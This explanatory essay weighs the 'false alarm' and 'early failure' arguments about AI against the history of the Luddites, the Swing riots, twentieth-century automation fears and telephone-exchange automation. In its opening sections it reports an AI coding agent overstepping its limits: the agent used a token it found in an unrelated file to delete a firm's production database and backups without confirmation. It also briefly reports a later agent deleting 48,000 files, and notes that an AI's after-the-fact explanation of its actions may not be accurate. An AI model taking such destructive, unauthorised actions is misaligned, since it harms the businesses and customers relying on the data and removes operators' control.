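# Past alarms over new tools, from machine-breaking to compilers, and what they imply for judging AI failures

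## Two arguments drawn from past alarms

New tools have often frightened the people who had to work or live with them, and people arguing about artificial intelligence (AI) rely heavily on that history. They usually cite it to reassure, because the world got richer despite fears of earlier machines. "Luddite", the name of the English textile workers who broke machines in the 1810s, is still an insult. NPR's *Get with the times* (2026) reports that David Friedberg, a tech investor and White House adviser, used it on a podcast against the idea that AI will destroy jobs. Brian Merchant, a journalist who calls himself a Luddite, reads the same history as a warning about technology that owners use to exploit people. Which reading is better supported depends on what exactly people feared and how the tools of the time went wrong.

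The appeal to history has to account for failures like the one at PocketOS, a small company whose software handles reservations, payments and customer records for car rental firms. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* recounts how, on 24 April 2026, an AI agent took nine seconds to delete the company's production database, which held the live data customers were using, along with the backups. The agent was built into the code editor Cursor and ran on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6.

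Jer Crane, the founder, published a long account the next day. The agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing, when a login failed. It searched for a token, a key that lets one program send commands to another, and found one in an unrelated file. Raj notes in *Claude's AI agent goes rogue, deletes firm's entire database in 9 seconds* that someone had created the token to add and remove web domains. But the token could also be used to delete a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data, and the agent used it to delete the volume.

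PocketOS's customers lost reservations and new signups, and some couldn't find records for people arriving to collect a car. The disruption lasted about 30 hours. According to *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company* (Leib, 2026), Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, said his team restored the data 30 minutes after he contacted Crane, and Railway changed the old pathway the agent had used so that it now delays deletions. Crane told ABC News that he was "still extremely bullish on AI".

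People respond to failures like this with two arguments from history. The first is that people have always panicked about new machines and have always turned out to be wrong. The second is that new tools always break a lot at first and then get better. These arguments are different, though they sound alike and people often make them together.

### The arguments as premises

The *false-alarm argument* runs:

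1. People met earlier new tools with fears of serious harm.
2. Those fears proved wrong.
3. Present fears of AI resemble the earlier fears in whatever made them wrong.
4. So present fears of AI deserve little weight.

The most explicit recent version is dossier.today's *The AI Moral Panic Will Pass, Just Like All The Other Ones*, which lists nine scares, from writing and the printing press to video games and the internet, and presents AI as the next. The article grants that this time could be different and treats the matter as a bet. Read sensibly, the argument is about how much weight to give a fear, so one past alarm that came true wouldn't refute it. But anyone making the bet needs a reason to think the new case belongs with the old ones (forecasters call the set of comparable past cases a *reference class*). That reason is premise 3, which people who make the argument mostly leave unstated.

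Premise 2 also needs past fears to have been wrong, which doesn't follow from things having worked out. The title of Schlott's (2026) commentary for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington, begins *Artificial Intelligence Is Scary* and goes on to say that history shows technology making lives better, not worse. Even if that's true on the whole, a weaver who expected a machine to ruin his trade could still have been right. Mint's *Why fears over an AI apocalypse could do India good* says of industrialisation generally that new industries and greater wealth came eventually, but some workers never benefited.

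The *early-failure argument* runs:

1. Useful tools of the past failed often when they were young.
2. Those tools improved until people could rely on them.
3. AI is a tool of the same sort, and it is still young.
4. So AI's present failures are a passing stage.

Programmers like to make this argument using compilers, the programs that translate what a programmer writes into instructions a machine can run. Early compilers were less reliable than later ones, as O'Reilly's *Can Language Models Replace Compilers?* notes, and today hardly anyone checks their output by hand. The objection is to premise 3. *Worth Reading* (2026), a post on a networking blog, accepts that decades of bug-fixing have made compilers "pretty much bug-free", but adds that they were deterministic from the start, meaning the same input always gave the same output. It objects that AI coding tools are neither deterministic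 nor close to bug-free. *Can chatbots craft correct code?* (2025), from the software security firm Trail of Bits, also treats determinism as the difference that matters. Deciding whether it matters that much would take a closer comparison of the two tools, but premises 1 and 2 could be entirely true of compilers while premise 3 fails.

The PocketOS repair gives the early-failure argument only weak support. Railway fixed its own deletion pathway within days, but the model that guessed wrong was the same model the following week. Safer surroundings help, and many tools have become tolerable that way, but they are weak evidence that the tool itself is outgrowing its failures.

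### Why the two are independent

The false-alarm argument can be made without examining an AI system, because its evidence is the track record of the people who worry and an explanation of why they keep getting it wrong. Pitcher (2026), for instance, describes a mixture of "eschatological hysteria and Luddism" in *AI alarmism is all too human*, and suspects that people in the industry spread scare stories because attention brings investment. TechCentral.ie's *Don't panic! It's always been like this!* cites work by George Gaskell of the London School of Economics, who argued in 1999 that the volume of media coverage predicted public fear better than the underlying risk did.

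This makes the argument convenient but also limits it, because a person with a financial reason to say that AI is dangerous may still be right. Even the TechCentral.ie column, which makes fun of past scares, concedes that the loudest warnings now come from the people building AI, and calls this a new development worth watching. Pitcher explains the same warnings as publicity. The track record of outside moralists doesn't settle which view is right, because the people building AI are a different group with better access to the technology.

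The early-failure argument is about the tool, and its evidence is the tool's failure rate over time. Even if every alarmist in history was wrong, it wouldn't follow that next year's coding agents will delete fewer databases. And if agents do become dependable, that wouldn't show that people were foolish to worry about their effect on jobs or schools. An alarm could also prove false without the tool ever improving, if everyone stopped using it before it caused the feared disaster.

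In practice, people mix the two arguments. Das (2025), a programmer working through his own reluctance to use AI, reminds himself that compilers met the same backlash and later became indispensable. He is combining a fact about how programmers reacted with a fact about how useful compilers turned out to be. His conclusion, that he shouldn't dismiss AI coding, is modest enough to hold anyway. The stronger conclusion, that nobody needs to worry, would need each argument to hold on its own.

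### Four fears under one word

"Panic" covers at least four different fears, and evidence against one of them can leave the rest standing.

*Lost work* is the fear that a machine will take people's jobs or lower their pay. In Ireland, 71% of respondents to a survey by the bank PTSB said they were worried about their jobs, noticeably more than the year before. The TechCentral.ie column that reports this figure calls the concern reasonable but dismisses the fear of killer robots in the next sentence. So even a writer sceptical of panics sorts the fears before judging them.

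*Lost skill* is a separate matter, because people can keep their jobs and still become worse at them. One form is *deskilling*, in which a machine that less trained people can run replaces the skill of trained workers. In another form, people never acquire the skill. Mint's article argues that entry-level jobs teach graduates how an industry works, so a company that automates routine tasks may also lose its means of training them. Experienced workers complain of losing skill they already have. Rickard takes one such complaint as his title, *AI-generated code is making me a worse developer*, and compares it with what programmers once said about compilers.

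*Bad output* is the fear that the tool will produce wrong or shoddy work. It's the main complaint of people who reject the comparison between AI tools and compilers.

*Harm to third parties* falls on people who neither bought nor ran the tool. For example, a driver at a rental desk in April with no booking on the system had made no decision about AI agents.

The dossier.today article lists three of the four in one sentence: AI will take every job (lost work), bury the culture in "synthetic slop" (bad output) and drain the rivers to supply its data centres (harm to third parties). Each needs its own answer, because a good record on employment is not evidence about water use.

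The early-failure argument addresses only some of these fears. If it succeeds, it answers the fear of bad output, and the fear of harm to third parties to the extent that bad output causes the harm. It doesn't answer the fear of lost work or lost skill. Greater reliability may make both losses worse, for junior programmers among others, because employers hand more work to a machine that has stopped making mistakes.

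### The computing terms

A program can work out a car rental bill by multiplying the number of days by the daily rate. In *assembly language*, a programmer writes the machine's own instructions by name, one at a time, so the job takes about three lines, which load the days, multiply them by the rate and store the result. In a higher-level language such as FORTRAN, the programmer writes BILL = DAYS * RATE, and a *compiler* translates that line into the load, the multiplication and the store. Haldar recounts that many working programmers of the 1950s resisted such languages.

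An *IDE*, or integrated development environment, is an editor that also completes, builds and debugs code. For example, when a programmer types the first two letters of BILL, the editor offers the rest. A *cloud platform* is computing and storage that customers rent over the network from a provider who runs the machines. PocketOS rented space for its database from Railway in this way.

A *coding assistant* is an AI system that writes code on request for a person to accept, change or reject. For example, a programmer might ask it for code to calculate a late-return fee, then read the few lines it produces before deciding whether to use them. Today's assistants run on large language models (LLMs), which are programs trained on huge amounts of text to generate more text. The essay *Let's talk about LLMs* uses "LLM coding" for any use of an LLM to generate code. The term is convenient, but it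 obscures a difference that matters a great deal for judging failures.

An *AI agent*, by contrast, chooses and carries out a series of actions with tools to reach a goal that someone gave it. Told to fix the late-return fee, an agent might find the file, edit it, run the tests and put the new version online. According to Live Science, an agent can search files, use login keys and contact outside services, unlike an ordinary chatbot, so a wrong guess can become a business disaster. *Autonomy* is the degree to which a system selects its own actions without a person approving each one. The agent at PocketOS, which deleted a volume with no confirmation step, had much more autonomy than an agent that asks before every command.

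### Six questions for comparing failures

The six questions below can be used to compare failures from different eras, such as a ruined piece of cloth and a deleted database. The list was made for this reference, and someone else might reasonably choose different questions. Each question is followed by the answer for PocketOS.

1. *Is the failure visible?* People can fix what they notice. Nobody at PocketOS could miss an empty database, whereas a program that overcharged every renter by one per cent might run for years.
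2. *How far can it spread?* One call to Railway took out live data and backups that rental companies across the country relied on. Landymore, in *Claude Deleted a Company's Entire Database*, reports that the token gave "blanket authority" and that nobody at the company knew it existed, so the possible damage was larger than anyone there had reckoned.
3. *Can it be undone?* The data came back, because Railway kept disaster backups offsite. Until then Crane believed he had lost three months of reservations. The hours that rental clerks spent without records were gone for good.
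4. *Who bears the cost?* Partly PocketOS, which had chosen to use the agent, and partly its customers, which hadn't. An entry in a public monitor of AI incidents, OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), with an AI-generated summary that carries no official view, cites direct harm to both.
5. *Does it become rarer as the tool matures?* One incident can't answer this, and neither can a handful. In September 2026 an agent running in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds, according to Fadilpašić (2026), in *'I broke something'*. That shows such failures still happened five months later. Whether they had become rarer per task is another matter, and the answer needs a count of all the tasks that went fine.
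6. *Did the tool itself choose the harmful action?* "Choose" implies nothing about consciousness here. It means that no person specified the action and that the system could have done something else. By that test the PocketOS agent did choose. Crane wrote that it acted "entirely on its own initiative", and Cooper called it a "rogue customer AI".

Crane and Cooper disagree about whose arrangements let the agent destroy the data. Cooper pointed to the customer's token as well as Railway's old pathway. Crane, posting as lifeof_jer, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, blamed systemic failures at two vendors. No one disputes that the agent issued the command, but the "confession" in Crane's title is poor evidence of why it did. Landymore warns that Crane's account relies heavily on the AI's own diagnosis, and a language model asked to explain a mistake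 will produce a plausible explanation whether or not it matches what happened inside the system.

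## Machine-breaking in England, 1811 to 1832

Between 1811 and 1832 English workers destroyed well over a thousand machines in disputes over pay, quality or jobs. Machine-breaking was more than a century old by then, but two waves became famous. The Luddite attacks on textile machinery began in Nottinghamshire in November 1811, and the Swing riots, in which farm labourers attacked threshing machines, began in Kent in August 1830. The Luddites came from three trades in three regions, though people who use the label today tend to picture one group of workers facing one kind of machine. Their complaints differed enough that one group could have been right and another wrong.

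### Three trades and their machines

The framework-knitters of Nottinghamshire, Leicestershire and Derbyshire did not object to the stocking frame, the basic machine of their trade. William Lee invented it in 1589. It formed a whole row of loops at once, while a hand-knitter made them one at a time. Knitters worked at home or in small shops, usually on a rented frame. A good knitter widened and narrowed the fabric on the frame, so that the stocking came off in the right shape with firm edges.

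The knitters objected to how employers used newer, wider frames. A wide frame produced a broad, flat piece of knitting, which workers cut into stocking shapes and sewed up. These "cut-ups" were cheap, but they tended to come apart because cutting knitted fabric leaves loose loops along the edge. They also took less training to make, so the hosiers (the merchants who controlled the trade) could hire people who hadn't served an apprenticeship. The knitters wanted an end to cut-ups and unapprenticed labour, and a return to the old piece rates. Bad output, lost skill and lower pay were one grievance, since shoddy stockings lowered the price of good ones. In National Geographic's *Before AI skeptics, Luddites raged against the machine … literally*, Gavin Mueller, who teaches digital culture at the University of Amsterdam and wrote *Breaking Things at Work*, stresses the craftsmen's pride in their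 work.

Some of the machine-breakers' grievances had nothing to do with machines. According to Hansard, the record of debates in Parliament, J. Smith, the member for Nottingham, told the Commons in February 1812 that some employers paid in shoes, linen or food at inflated prices, so that a man owed twenty shillings got about fifteen shillings' worth. Richard Ryder, the Home Secretary, traced the trouble to a boom. He said that people outside the trade bought knitting frames to rent out when South American markets opened to British trade, and that the market began to fail about two years later.

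In the West Riding of Yorkshire, croppers finished woollen cloth by brushing up its surface with teasels and then shearing the raised fibres level with enormous hand shears. The quality of their work greatly affected the price of the cloth. Two machines took over nearly all of this work. The gig mill brushed the cloth by running it against a rotating drum set with teasels. The shearing frame used water or steam power to move several pairs of shears across the cloth, and a less skilled worker could operate it. According to MyLearning, a site of teaching materials from museums and archives, mill owners could pay these operators less.

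A statute of the 1550s had already banned the gig mill, and the croppers spent years asking Parliament to enforce the ban, until Parliament repealed it in 1809. E. P. Thompson, in *The Making of the English Working Class* (1963), records milder proposals from the same period. One was to bring the machines in gradually and find other work for the men they displaced. Another was to tax machine-dressed cloth and spend the money on the unemployed.

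In April 1812, crowds attacked mills at Middleton and Westhoughton that used power looms, which wove cloth by steam power. Few mills had these looms yet, so they were still mostly a future threat to the cotton weavers of Lancashire and the nearby part of Cheshire. The weavers' pay was already falling, in a trade that had taken in huge numbers of newcomers, and their main demand had been for a legal minimum wage, which the Commons refused in 1808.

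### Soldiers, a hanging statute and the York trials

The Nottinghamshire attacks followed a bad harvest. According to a Murray State University history of the movement, stocking knitters gathered in the woods near Bulwell in November 1811 and attacked several workshops, led by a man who called himself Ned Ludd after a legendary figure. The National Archives' *Record revealed* reproduces a proclamation of 23 December that threatened death to anyone who hurt Ned's cause. The knitters and hosiers were also negotiating in public that month.

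Ryder told the Commons on 14 February that rioters had broken nearly 1,000 frames. The government had sent 900 cavalry and 1,000 infantry to Nottingham in under four weeks, a force he called larger than any earlier local disturbance had needed. It sent two more regiments in January. The number of troops rose to about 12,000 as the attacks spread north, according to *The English Luddites and Machine Breaking*, a Macmillan textbook chapter.

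The soldiers achieved little in Nottinghamshire. The frames stood in scattered houses, and men could wreck them with very little noise. In bands of about fifty, some men stood guard around a village while the rest went from house to house. Ryder admitted that men once broke frames in sight of the troops.

Under an act of 1788, breaking a stocking frame already carried 14 years' transportation (exile to a penal colony). Ryder asked Parliament to make it a hanging offence. His critics replied that the problem was getting witnesses to speak and juries to convict, and that a death penalty would make both less willing. C. W. Wynn wanted to hear of convictions under the old act before anyone declared it useless. Even the minister who moved the bill's third reading recommended it, according to Hansard, "not in the certainty, but in the hope" that it would work. Earl Grosvenor complained in the Lords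 that a person could hang for entering a house without force and damaging a piece of lace (Hansard, 2 March).

Lord Byron, aged 24, used his first speech in the Lords to oppose the bill. According to Hansard, he had just come from Nottinghamshire, where rioters had broken forty frames the evening before he left, and he argued that only absolute want could have driven industrious people to it. He accepted the craftsmen's view of the new goods, which he said the trade called "Spider work" and merchants couldn't sell at home. But he mostly blamed eighteen years of war policy. He thought the new frames might have enriched the master without hurting the workman if trade had been good, but with stock rotting in warehouses they made the distress worse. Parliament passed the bill anyway, as a temporary measure.

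The violence went further in Yorkshire. On 11 April 1812 a crowd attacked Rawfolds Mill, but armed men inside drove it off. Later that month four men shot William Horsfall, a manufacturer, in daylight on a public road near Huddersfield. The government sent a special commission of judges to York Castle in January 1813. The WorldCat entry for the printed trial record, *Report of proceedings under Commissions of Oyer & Terminer and Gaol Delivery*, gives the number of accused as sixty-four.

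The authorities hanged George Mellor, William Thorpe and Thomas Smith on 8 January 1813 for Horsfall's murder. The next morning, eight croppers, the oldest of them 32, went on trial for beginning to demolish Rawfolds Mill (Luddite Bicentenary, *The trial of the men accused of attacking Rawfolds Mill*, 2013). The court also convicted men of administering an unlawful oath, and Luddite Bicentenary's *Baron Thomson passes sentence on the convicted Luddites* (2013) prints the judge's address to them. The authorities hanged fourteen more men on 16 January (Executed Today, *1813*). The new capital statute did not apply to the mill cases because it covered only stocking frames, lace frames and other knitting machinery. Macmillan estimates that sixty to seventy men were hanged across the whole movement, seventeen of them at York.

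### Bargaining or rebellion

*The machine breakers* (Hobsbawm, 1952) described machine-breaking as "collective bargaining by riot", rejecting historians' long-held view that it was pointless resistance to progress. Workers scattered across hundreds of cottages couldn't easily hold a strike together, and Parliament had banned unions in 1799. Wrecking an employer's property put pressure on him and stopped anyone else from doing the work. On this reading, the machine didn't have to be new or labour-saving, as long as losing it would hurt its owner.

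The Midlands evidence fits his account well. Knitters often spared the frames of hosiers who paid the agreed rates and broke those of hosiers who undercut them. If the knitters were enforcing those rates rather than making a prediction about machinery, they are a poor example for the false-alarm argument.

Yorkshire fits poorly with the claim, now often made from this evidence, that the Luddites weren't against technology. The croppers there had tried for years to keep the gig mill illegal. They had good reason to dislike the machine itself, since it was hard to imagine a piece rate at which their skill would still be worth much once mills had both machines. Even the compromises Thompson records were meant to slow the introduction of machinery or pay for its effects.

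Thompson thought wages were only part of the Luddites' grievance. Parliament was dismantling the old laws on wages, apprenticeship and machinery while keeping its ban on unions, and he saw the Luddites as defending the older idea that a trade had obligations to the people who lived by it. He also thought the northern movement came close to revolution.

A secret committee of the Commons had been similarly alarmed in July 1812. Its report, in Hansard, describes night drills, roll-calls by number, raids for arms and an oath to pursue traitors to the death. Later critics, including Malcolm Thomis, have argued that Thompson trusted this sort of evidence too much, since much of it came from informers and frightened magistrates. A dissenting member complained at the time that the committee had twice refused to examine witnesses and had relied entirely on papers the government already held. The committee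 admitted that it couldn't say what the men's ultimate object was. It reported that raiders generally took weapons or broke machines and left other property alone, which suggests discipline but doesn't show that they were planning a revolution. Neither Thompson nor his critics deny that the workers had real complaints about their trades.

### The threshing machine and the Swing riots

Farm labourers in 1830 had a simpler grievance, which was that threshing machines were replacing them. Threshing means beating grain loose from the husk, and men did it by hand with flails through the winter, when farms had little other work. It provided up to half of a labourer's winter income. Andrew Meikle's threshing machine of 1786 raised output per worker about fivefold with horses and tenfold with water power, and women and boys could run it.

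The first models were expensive and often broke down, so they spread slowly. After 1810 they became cheaper and more reliable, and farmers bought them faster. This pattern fits the early-failure argument, but the labourers would have been better off if the machines had kept breaking down.

More than 3,000 incidents followed across 45 counties, including arson, looting and attacks on the authorities. Rioters attacked 514 threshing machines in the second half of 1830. Many threatening letters were signed "Captain Swing", who was a mythical figure like Ned Ludd. Army units ended the unrest, and a special commission passed 252 death sentences, though the authorities commuted most of them.

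The riots had other possible causes besides machines. The harvest of 1830 was poor, news of revolutions in France and Belgium had reached England, and enclosure, which turned common land into private farms, had already left many labourers with only their wages to live on. In *Rage against the Machines*, Caprettini and Voth (2020) tried to measure how much the threshing machine contributed. No list of the machines existed, so they searched 118,758 issues of 60 regional newspapers for the words "threshing machine" and found 549 advertisements, either for farms that had a machine or from manufacturers naming their customers. They added the machines recorded in official farm surveys and compared the result with riots in 9,674 parishes. Riots broke out in 13.6% of the parishes with no recorded machine and in 26.1% of those with one.

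That comparison could mislead in either direction. Farmers who expected trouble may have decided not to buy a machine, which would hide part of the effect. Or something else about a parish might have encouraged both machines and riots. To get around this, Caprettini and Voth used the soil:

1. Early machines could thresh only wheat at a profit.
2. Wheat grew badly on Britain's heavy clay, so a parish entirely on clay had about half as many machines as a parish with none.
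3. Clay had no connection with how much unrest a parish had seen before 1830, or with its population density or its spending on poor relief.
4. So if parishes with less clay rioted more in 1830, the likeliest explanation is that they had more threshing machines.

Wheat-growing parishes did riot more. Economists call a factor used in this way an instrumental variable. A sceptic can still object to step 4, because these parishes may have suffered more from something else specific to 1830, such as the bad harvest. But the absence of any earlier difference makes the machines the likely cause.

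The size of the estimate is harder to believe. It implies that each extra machine led to more than six extra riots, when the average parish had 0.3 riots and a plain regression gives about 0.4 per machine. Part of the explanation is that the newspapers missed most of the machines. Rioters attacked threshers in 320 parishes, but newspapers had carried advertisements for threshers in only 36 of them. If coverage was that thin everywhere, each recorded machine represents about nine real ones, and the estimated effect of a single machine falls to roughly 0.7 riots. Caprettini and Voth don't make this rough correction, but it gives a much more plausible number.

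Caprettini and Voth also found that in 1834, parishes with machines had winter unemployment of 7.6%, against 5.5% elsewhere, but the two groups didn't differ in summer, as a labourer worried about his winter wages would have expected. The link between machines and riots was about a third as strong near manufacturing towns, where labourers could leave for other work, and it was stronger where enclosure had gone furthest. They call these last two results only suggestive. They add that threshing was the main income for months of the year for the largest group of workers in most counties, whereas the later displacement of telephone operators, for example, was gradual and affected far fewer people.

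Breaking the machines may have succeeded in holding back new technology. An earlier working paper from the same project, also called *Rage Against the Machines*, reported that the adoption of new technology and patenting slowed for decades in areas where people rioted. This is weak evidence because the published article doesn't repeat the claim.

### Whether the workers were right

In the 1812 debate where Byron spoke, the Lord Chancellor made the false-alarm argument, or something very close to it, about the Luddites. He said that workers had a "mistaken notion" of their interests, because all these improvements in machinery were to their advantage. The Earl of Lauderdale agreed, and said nothing could be more certain than that better machinery improved the condition of the workers in the industry that used it, since it created more demand for their labour "in a very short time".

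Lauderdale could have pointed to the handloom weavers. Machine spinning made yarn cheap and created more weaving work than ever. *Slow Real Wage Growth during the Industrial Revolution* (Crafts, 2020) reports that the number of weavers grew from 37,000 in 1780 to 240,000 in 1820, and that their weekly money wage rose from 75 old pence in 1770 to 276 in 1805. The wage was back at 75 pence by 1830, and only 43,000 weavers remained by 1850.

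Someone who became a weaver at 20 in 1805 was 45 by the time pay had fallen back to its 1770 level. Wages fell 73% over those years, while prices fell much less. The power loom wasn't the only cause, since pay was already falling when few mills had one, partly because so many people had taken up weaving. But it made recovery impossible. The weavers who attacked power looms in 1812 had correctly identified, several years in advance, what would end their trade.

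The croppers' fears came true faster. In an 1817 petition quoted by Thompson, the croppers reported that 1,170 of the 3,378 in Yorkshire had no work and another 1,445 had only part-time work. They weren't neutral, but nobody thinks the trade recovered. The knitters' case is more mixed. The hand frame survived in hosiery until mid-century, so machines didn't abolish their jobs, and their poverty had as much to do with rents, rates and bad trade as with wide frames.

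David Ricardo, the leading economist of the time, at first thought much as Lauderdale did. In 1821 he added a chapter, "On Machinery", to his *Principles of Political Economy and Taxation* and announced that he had changed his mind. He wrote that the workers' opinion that machines often harmed them was "not founded on prejudice and error".

He explained why with an example. A capitalist has £20,000, of which £7,000 is in buildings and tools and £13,000 goes on supporting his workers. They produce goods worth £15,000 a year, which leaves him a profit of £2,000. One year he sets half of them to building a machine. At the end of that year he has a machine worth £7,500 and goods worth £7,500. He takes his usual £2,000 from the goods, which leaves £5,500 to pay workers the following year. His capital is still £20,000 and his profit is still £2,000, but the fund for wages has shrunk by more than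 half, and the workers supported by the lost part are out of a job.

The machine in Ricardo's example can do damage even if it works well. Ricardo still didn't conclude that anyone should stop it. He expected owners to pay for most machinery gradually out of new savings, which would do less damage, and he warned that a country that discouraged machines would drive its capital abroad.

It is not clear why Ricardo changed his mind. MIT Stone Center (2026) says in a summary that he did so after seeing weavers' wages collapse. *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* (Acemoglu and Johnson, 2024), the paper being summarized, says only that textile automation was "likely" the basis. The evidence doesn't support a stronger claim, because Ricardo's chapter argues from invented numbers. Acemoglu and Johnson conclude that automation raises wages if it comes with new tasks for people or enough hiring in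 related industries, and if workers have the power to claim a share of the gains. They note that cotton weavers' real wages did not rise for decades, while cotton became one of the largest sectors of the economy.

### What happened to wages in general

Weavers and croppers were a small part of the working population, so they could have lost out while most people gained. Whether most people gained is a separate dispute, and the answer depends on the *real wage*, which is pay adjusted for prices.

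Allen (2009) found in *Engels' pause* that output per worker in Britain grew by 46% between 1780 and 1840, while the real wage grew by only 12%. Over the next sixty years, output per worker grew by 90% and the real wage by 123%. He named the first period after Friedrich Engels, who wrote about the English working class in the 1840s. In Allen's model, new technology made capital scarce, which raised the profit rate from about 10% to over 20%. Owners saved and invested out of those profits, and once there was enough capital to go with the new technology, wages started to rise in line with output. Other historians blame the slow wage growth on the Napoleonic Wars and tariffs on grain, which kept food expensive. Allen thinks these may have been incidental, since his model reproduces the pattern without them.

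Crafts disputes Allen's output figure and what he makes of the gap. He also sets out how far apart the wage estimates are:

| Growth in Britain, 1780 to 1840 | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Output per worker, according to Allen | 46% |
| Output per worker, as Crafts recalculates it | 39% |
| Real wages, Charles Feinstein's series | 12% |
| Real wages, with Allen's own cost-of-living index | 18% |
| Real wages, Jane Humphries and Jacob Weisdorf's series | 35% |
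| Real wages, Gregory Clark's series | 46.5% |

Clark's numbers show no pause in wage growth. Allen examined earlier versions of them and wasn't persuaded. Crafts, who has no stake in defending Allen, also sees no good reason to prefer either of the two optimistic series. The low wage figures are therefore still defensible, and it's reasonable to think that ordinary workers gained little before 1840.

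Crafts's main objection is that profits grew at the expense of landowners rather than workers. Workers spent their wages largely on food and rent, while the economy increasingly produced things like cotton cloth, which was getting cheaper fast. Adjusted for the prices of what the country produced, pay roughly kept up with output over the longer run. Labour's share of national income was 55.8% in 1800 and 60.2% in 1860. On Crafts's figures, the share going to profits rose substantially, while the share going to landowners as rent fell from 21.8% in 1770 to 8.5% in 1860. He also points out that such fast population growth would have cut wages by about a quarter in earlier centuries, so even a small rise was something of an achievement.

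If Crafts is right, Engels was wrong to think that industrialists as a class got rich at the workers' expense. But a national average tells us little about the Luddites. Textiles, metals and machine-making together employed only 13.4% of workers even in 1851, so most of the people in that average never competed with a power loom. Crafts calls it misguided to look to the industrial revolution for a precedent of traumatic job losses across the whole labour market, which is compatible with his description, in the same paper, of mechanisation's effect on some workers as "devastating".

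The second premise of the false-alarm argument, that past fears proved wrong, therefore holds for only some of the fears of this period. Anyone who thought machinery would keep working people poor for ever was wrong, and by 1900 very wrong. But the croppers, handloom weavers and threshers mostly feared, correctly, that a particular machine would take away their own living.

The later gains also came too late to compensate them. A cropper who was 30 at the time of the Rawfolds attack was 58 in 1840, when the fast growth in Allen's wage figures begins. His grandchildren could buy cheaper cloth and earn better wages than he ever had, but those gains didn't help him pay his rent in 1817. The proposed tax on machine-dressed cloth would have passed some of the gain to the men who were losing by it within their lifetimes, but Parliament never adopted it.

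## Fears of mass unemployment from automation, 1930 to 2026

The croppers and handloom weavers feared for their own trades. In the twentieth century, some people predicted more broadly that machines would take over work faster than anyone could find other work for people. If they were right, displaced workers and their children would have no other trade to enter.

### Keynes, the Triple Revolution and the automation commission

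In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), the economist John Maynard Keynes gave the fear its name, *technological unemployment*. He defined it as unemployment that occurs when people discover ways of saving labour faster than they find new uses for it. Keynes was arguing against the gloom of the time. He called technological unemployment a "temporary phase of maladjustment" and attributed Britain's troubles to "growing-pains".

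Keynes correctly expected unemployment caused by new machines to be temporary. He also thought that within his own lifetime farming, mining and manufacturing might need only a quarter of the human effort they then took, and that people a century later would work about 15 hours a week. The 1930s were a poor test of these predictions, because the slump put millions out of work for reasons that had little to do with machines. British unemployment fell with rearmament and the war, and stayed low for a generation. Farms, mines and factories came to employ a far smaller share of workers, but people moved into shops, offices and hospitals and kept working full weeks instead of gaining the leisure Keynes had predicted. Robert Skidelsky, his biographer, argues in Project Syndicate's *Labor's Paradise Lost* that working hours stopped falling in the 1980s and that the well-off took most of the productivity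 gains from then on.

On 22 March 1964 a group of American academics, writers and activists, the Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution (1964), sent President Lyndon Johnson a more alarming forecast. Their memorandum described three upheavals: new weapons, the demand for human rights, and "cybernation", the combination of computers with self-regulating machines. They wrote that cybernation gave the economy "almost unlimited productive capacity" while needing less and less human labour. Because most people live on wages, the committee wanted the government to guarantee everyone an income, whether or not they had a job. A magazine article from the same year, available online in CESJ (2012), called the signatories "far-out thinkers".

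Congress set up the National Commission on Technology, Automation, and Economic Progress. Its members included Walter Reuther, who led the car workers' union, Thomas Watson Jr, who ran IBM, and the economist Robert Solow. In its 1966 report, the commission accepted that machines were eliminating particular jobs, but concluded that how many people were out of work, and for how long, depended much more on total demand for goods and services. It therefore rejected the memorandum's forecast, but it still recommended something like the memorandum's remedy, with a minimum family income and public jobs for people who couldn't find others.

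The US unemployment rate averaged 5.2% in 1964 and 3.5% in 1969. A tax cut and spending on the Vietnam War raised demand in those years, so the fall doesn't show that machines were harmless. But if machines had been eliminating jobs as fast as the memorandum claimed, extra spending could hardly have brought unemployment down so far. The memorandum was a false alarm about the total number of jobs.

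### How displaced work comes back

Economists have an explanation for why total employment usually recovers. In an invented example, a workshop sells shirts at £10 each, of which £6 goes to wages. A machine halves the labour in each shirt, saving £3, and costs £1 a shirt to run.

1. *Cheaper output.* Competition forces the workshop to pass on the saving, and the price falls to £8.
2. *Higher demand for shirts.* Each shirt now takes half as much labour, so the workshop can keep all its workers only if it sells twice as many. A price cut of a fifth rarely doubles sales, though it might if most people couldn't afford the product before.
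3. *Higher demand for other things.* A customer who buys no extra shirts has £2 left over from each one. Spending it pays somebody's wages elsewhere.
4. *New tasks.* Employers find uses for the workers who are now available, sometimes in jobs that didn't exist before.

Any of these steps can fail. If the workshop has no competitors, the owner can keep the £2 as profit, and it reaches other workers only when he spends or invests it. In a slump, customers may not spend what they save. The new jobs may be in another town, need different training or pay less. Even when new jobs appear, wages in general can lag behind output for decades, as they did during Engels' pause.

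People must also be able to do the new tasks better or more cheaply than machines. Those who expect AI to differ from earlier machines usually point to this condition, because a sufficiently general machine could do the new tasks too. The history of shirts, or of anything else made by specialised machines, can't settle whether they are right.

*AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026) argues that job losses show up before job creation. It follows American employment from 1978 and separates firms that already existed from those founded later. Successive groups of new firms kept about 80% of the jobs they started with. Someone who watches only established employers could therefore see the losses and miss many of the replacements.

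### The telephone operators

The automation of American telephone exchanges is one of the clearest examples of jobs being lost and replaced. In 1920 about 4% of young, white, American-born working women were telephone operators, and AT&T employed more women than any other firm in the country. Operators connected calls by plugging wires into a switchboard. The work got harder as the network grew, because each new subscriber could call every existing one.

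Mechanical switching let callers connect their own calls. Each turn of a rotary dial sent electrical pulses down the line, and the pulses moved equipment at the exchange until it completed the circuit. AT&T expected the new equipment to cut the number of operators in large cities by up to 80%. The change took almost sixty years nationally, but each local switch, called a cutover, took only minutes, as engineers cut the wires from the switchboard and connected them to the machine.

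*Answering the Call of Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2024) compares cities that switched to dial telephones at different times. Lawrence, Massachusetts, switched in December 1924, while Lowell, a similar manufacturing town ten miles away, waited until March 1939. If young women's employment had fallen in Lawrence after 1924 but not in Lowell, automation would be the likely reason. But two towns could differ for other reasons, so Feigenbaum and Gross searched company archives and over 26,000 newspaper pages to find when other places switched. Their sample covers about 2,850 towns and cities of up to 100,000 people, 261 of which had switched by 1940.

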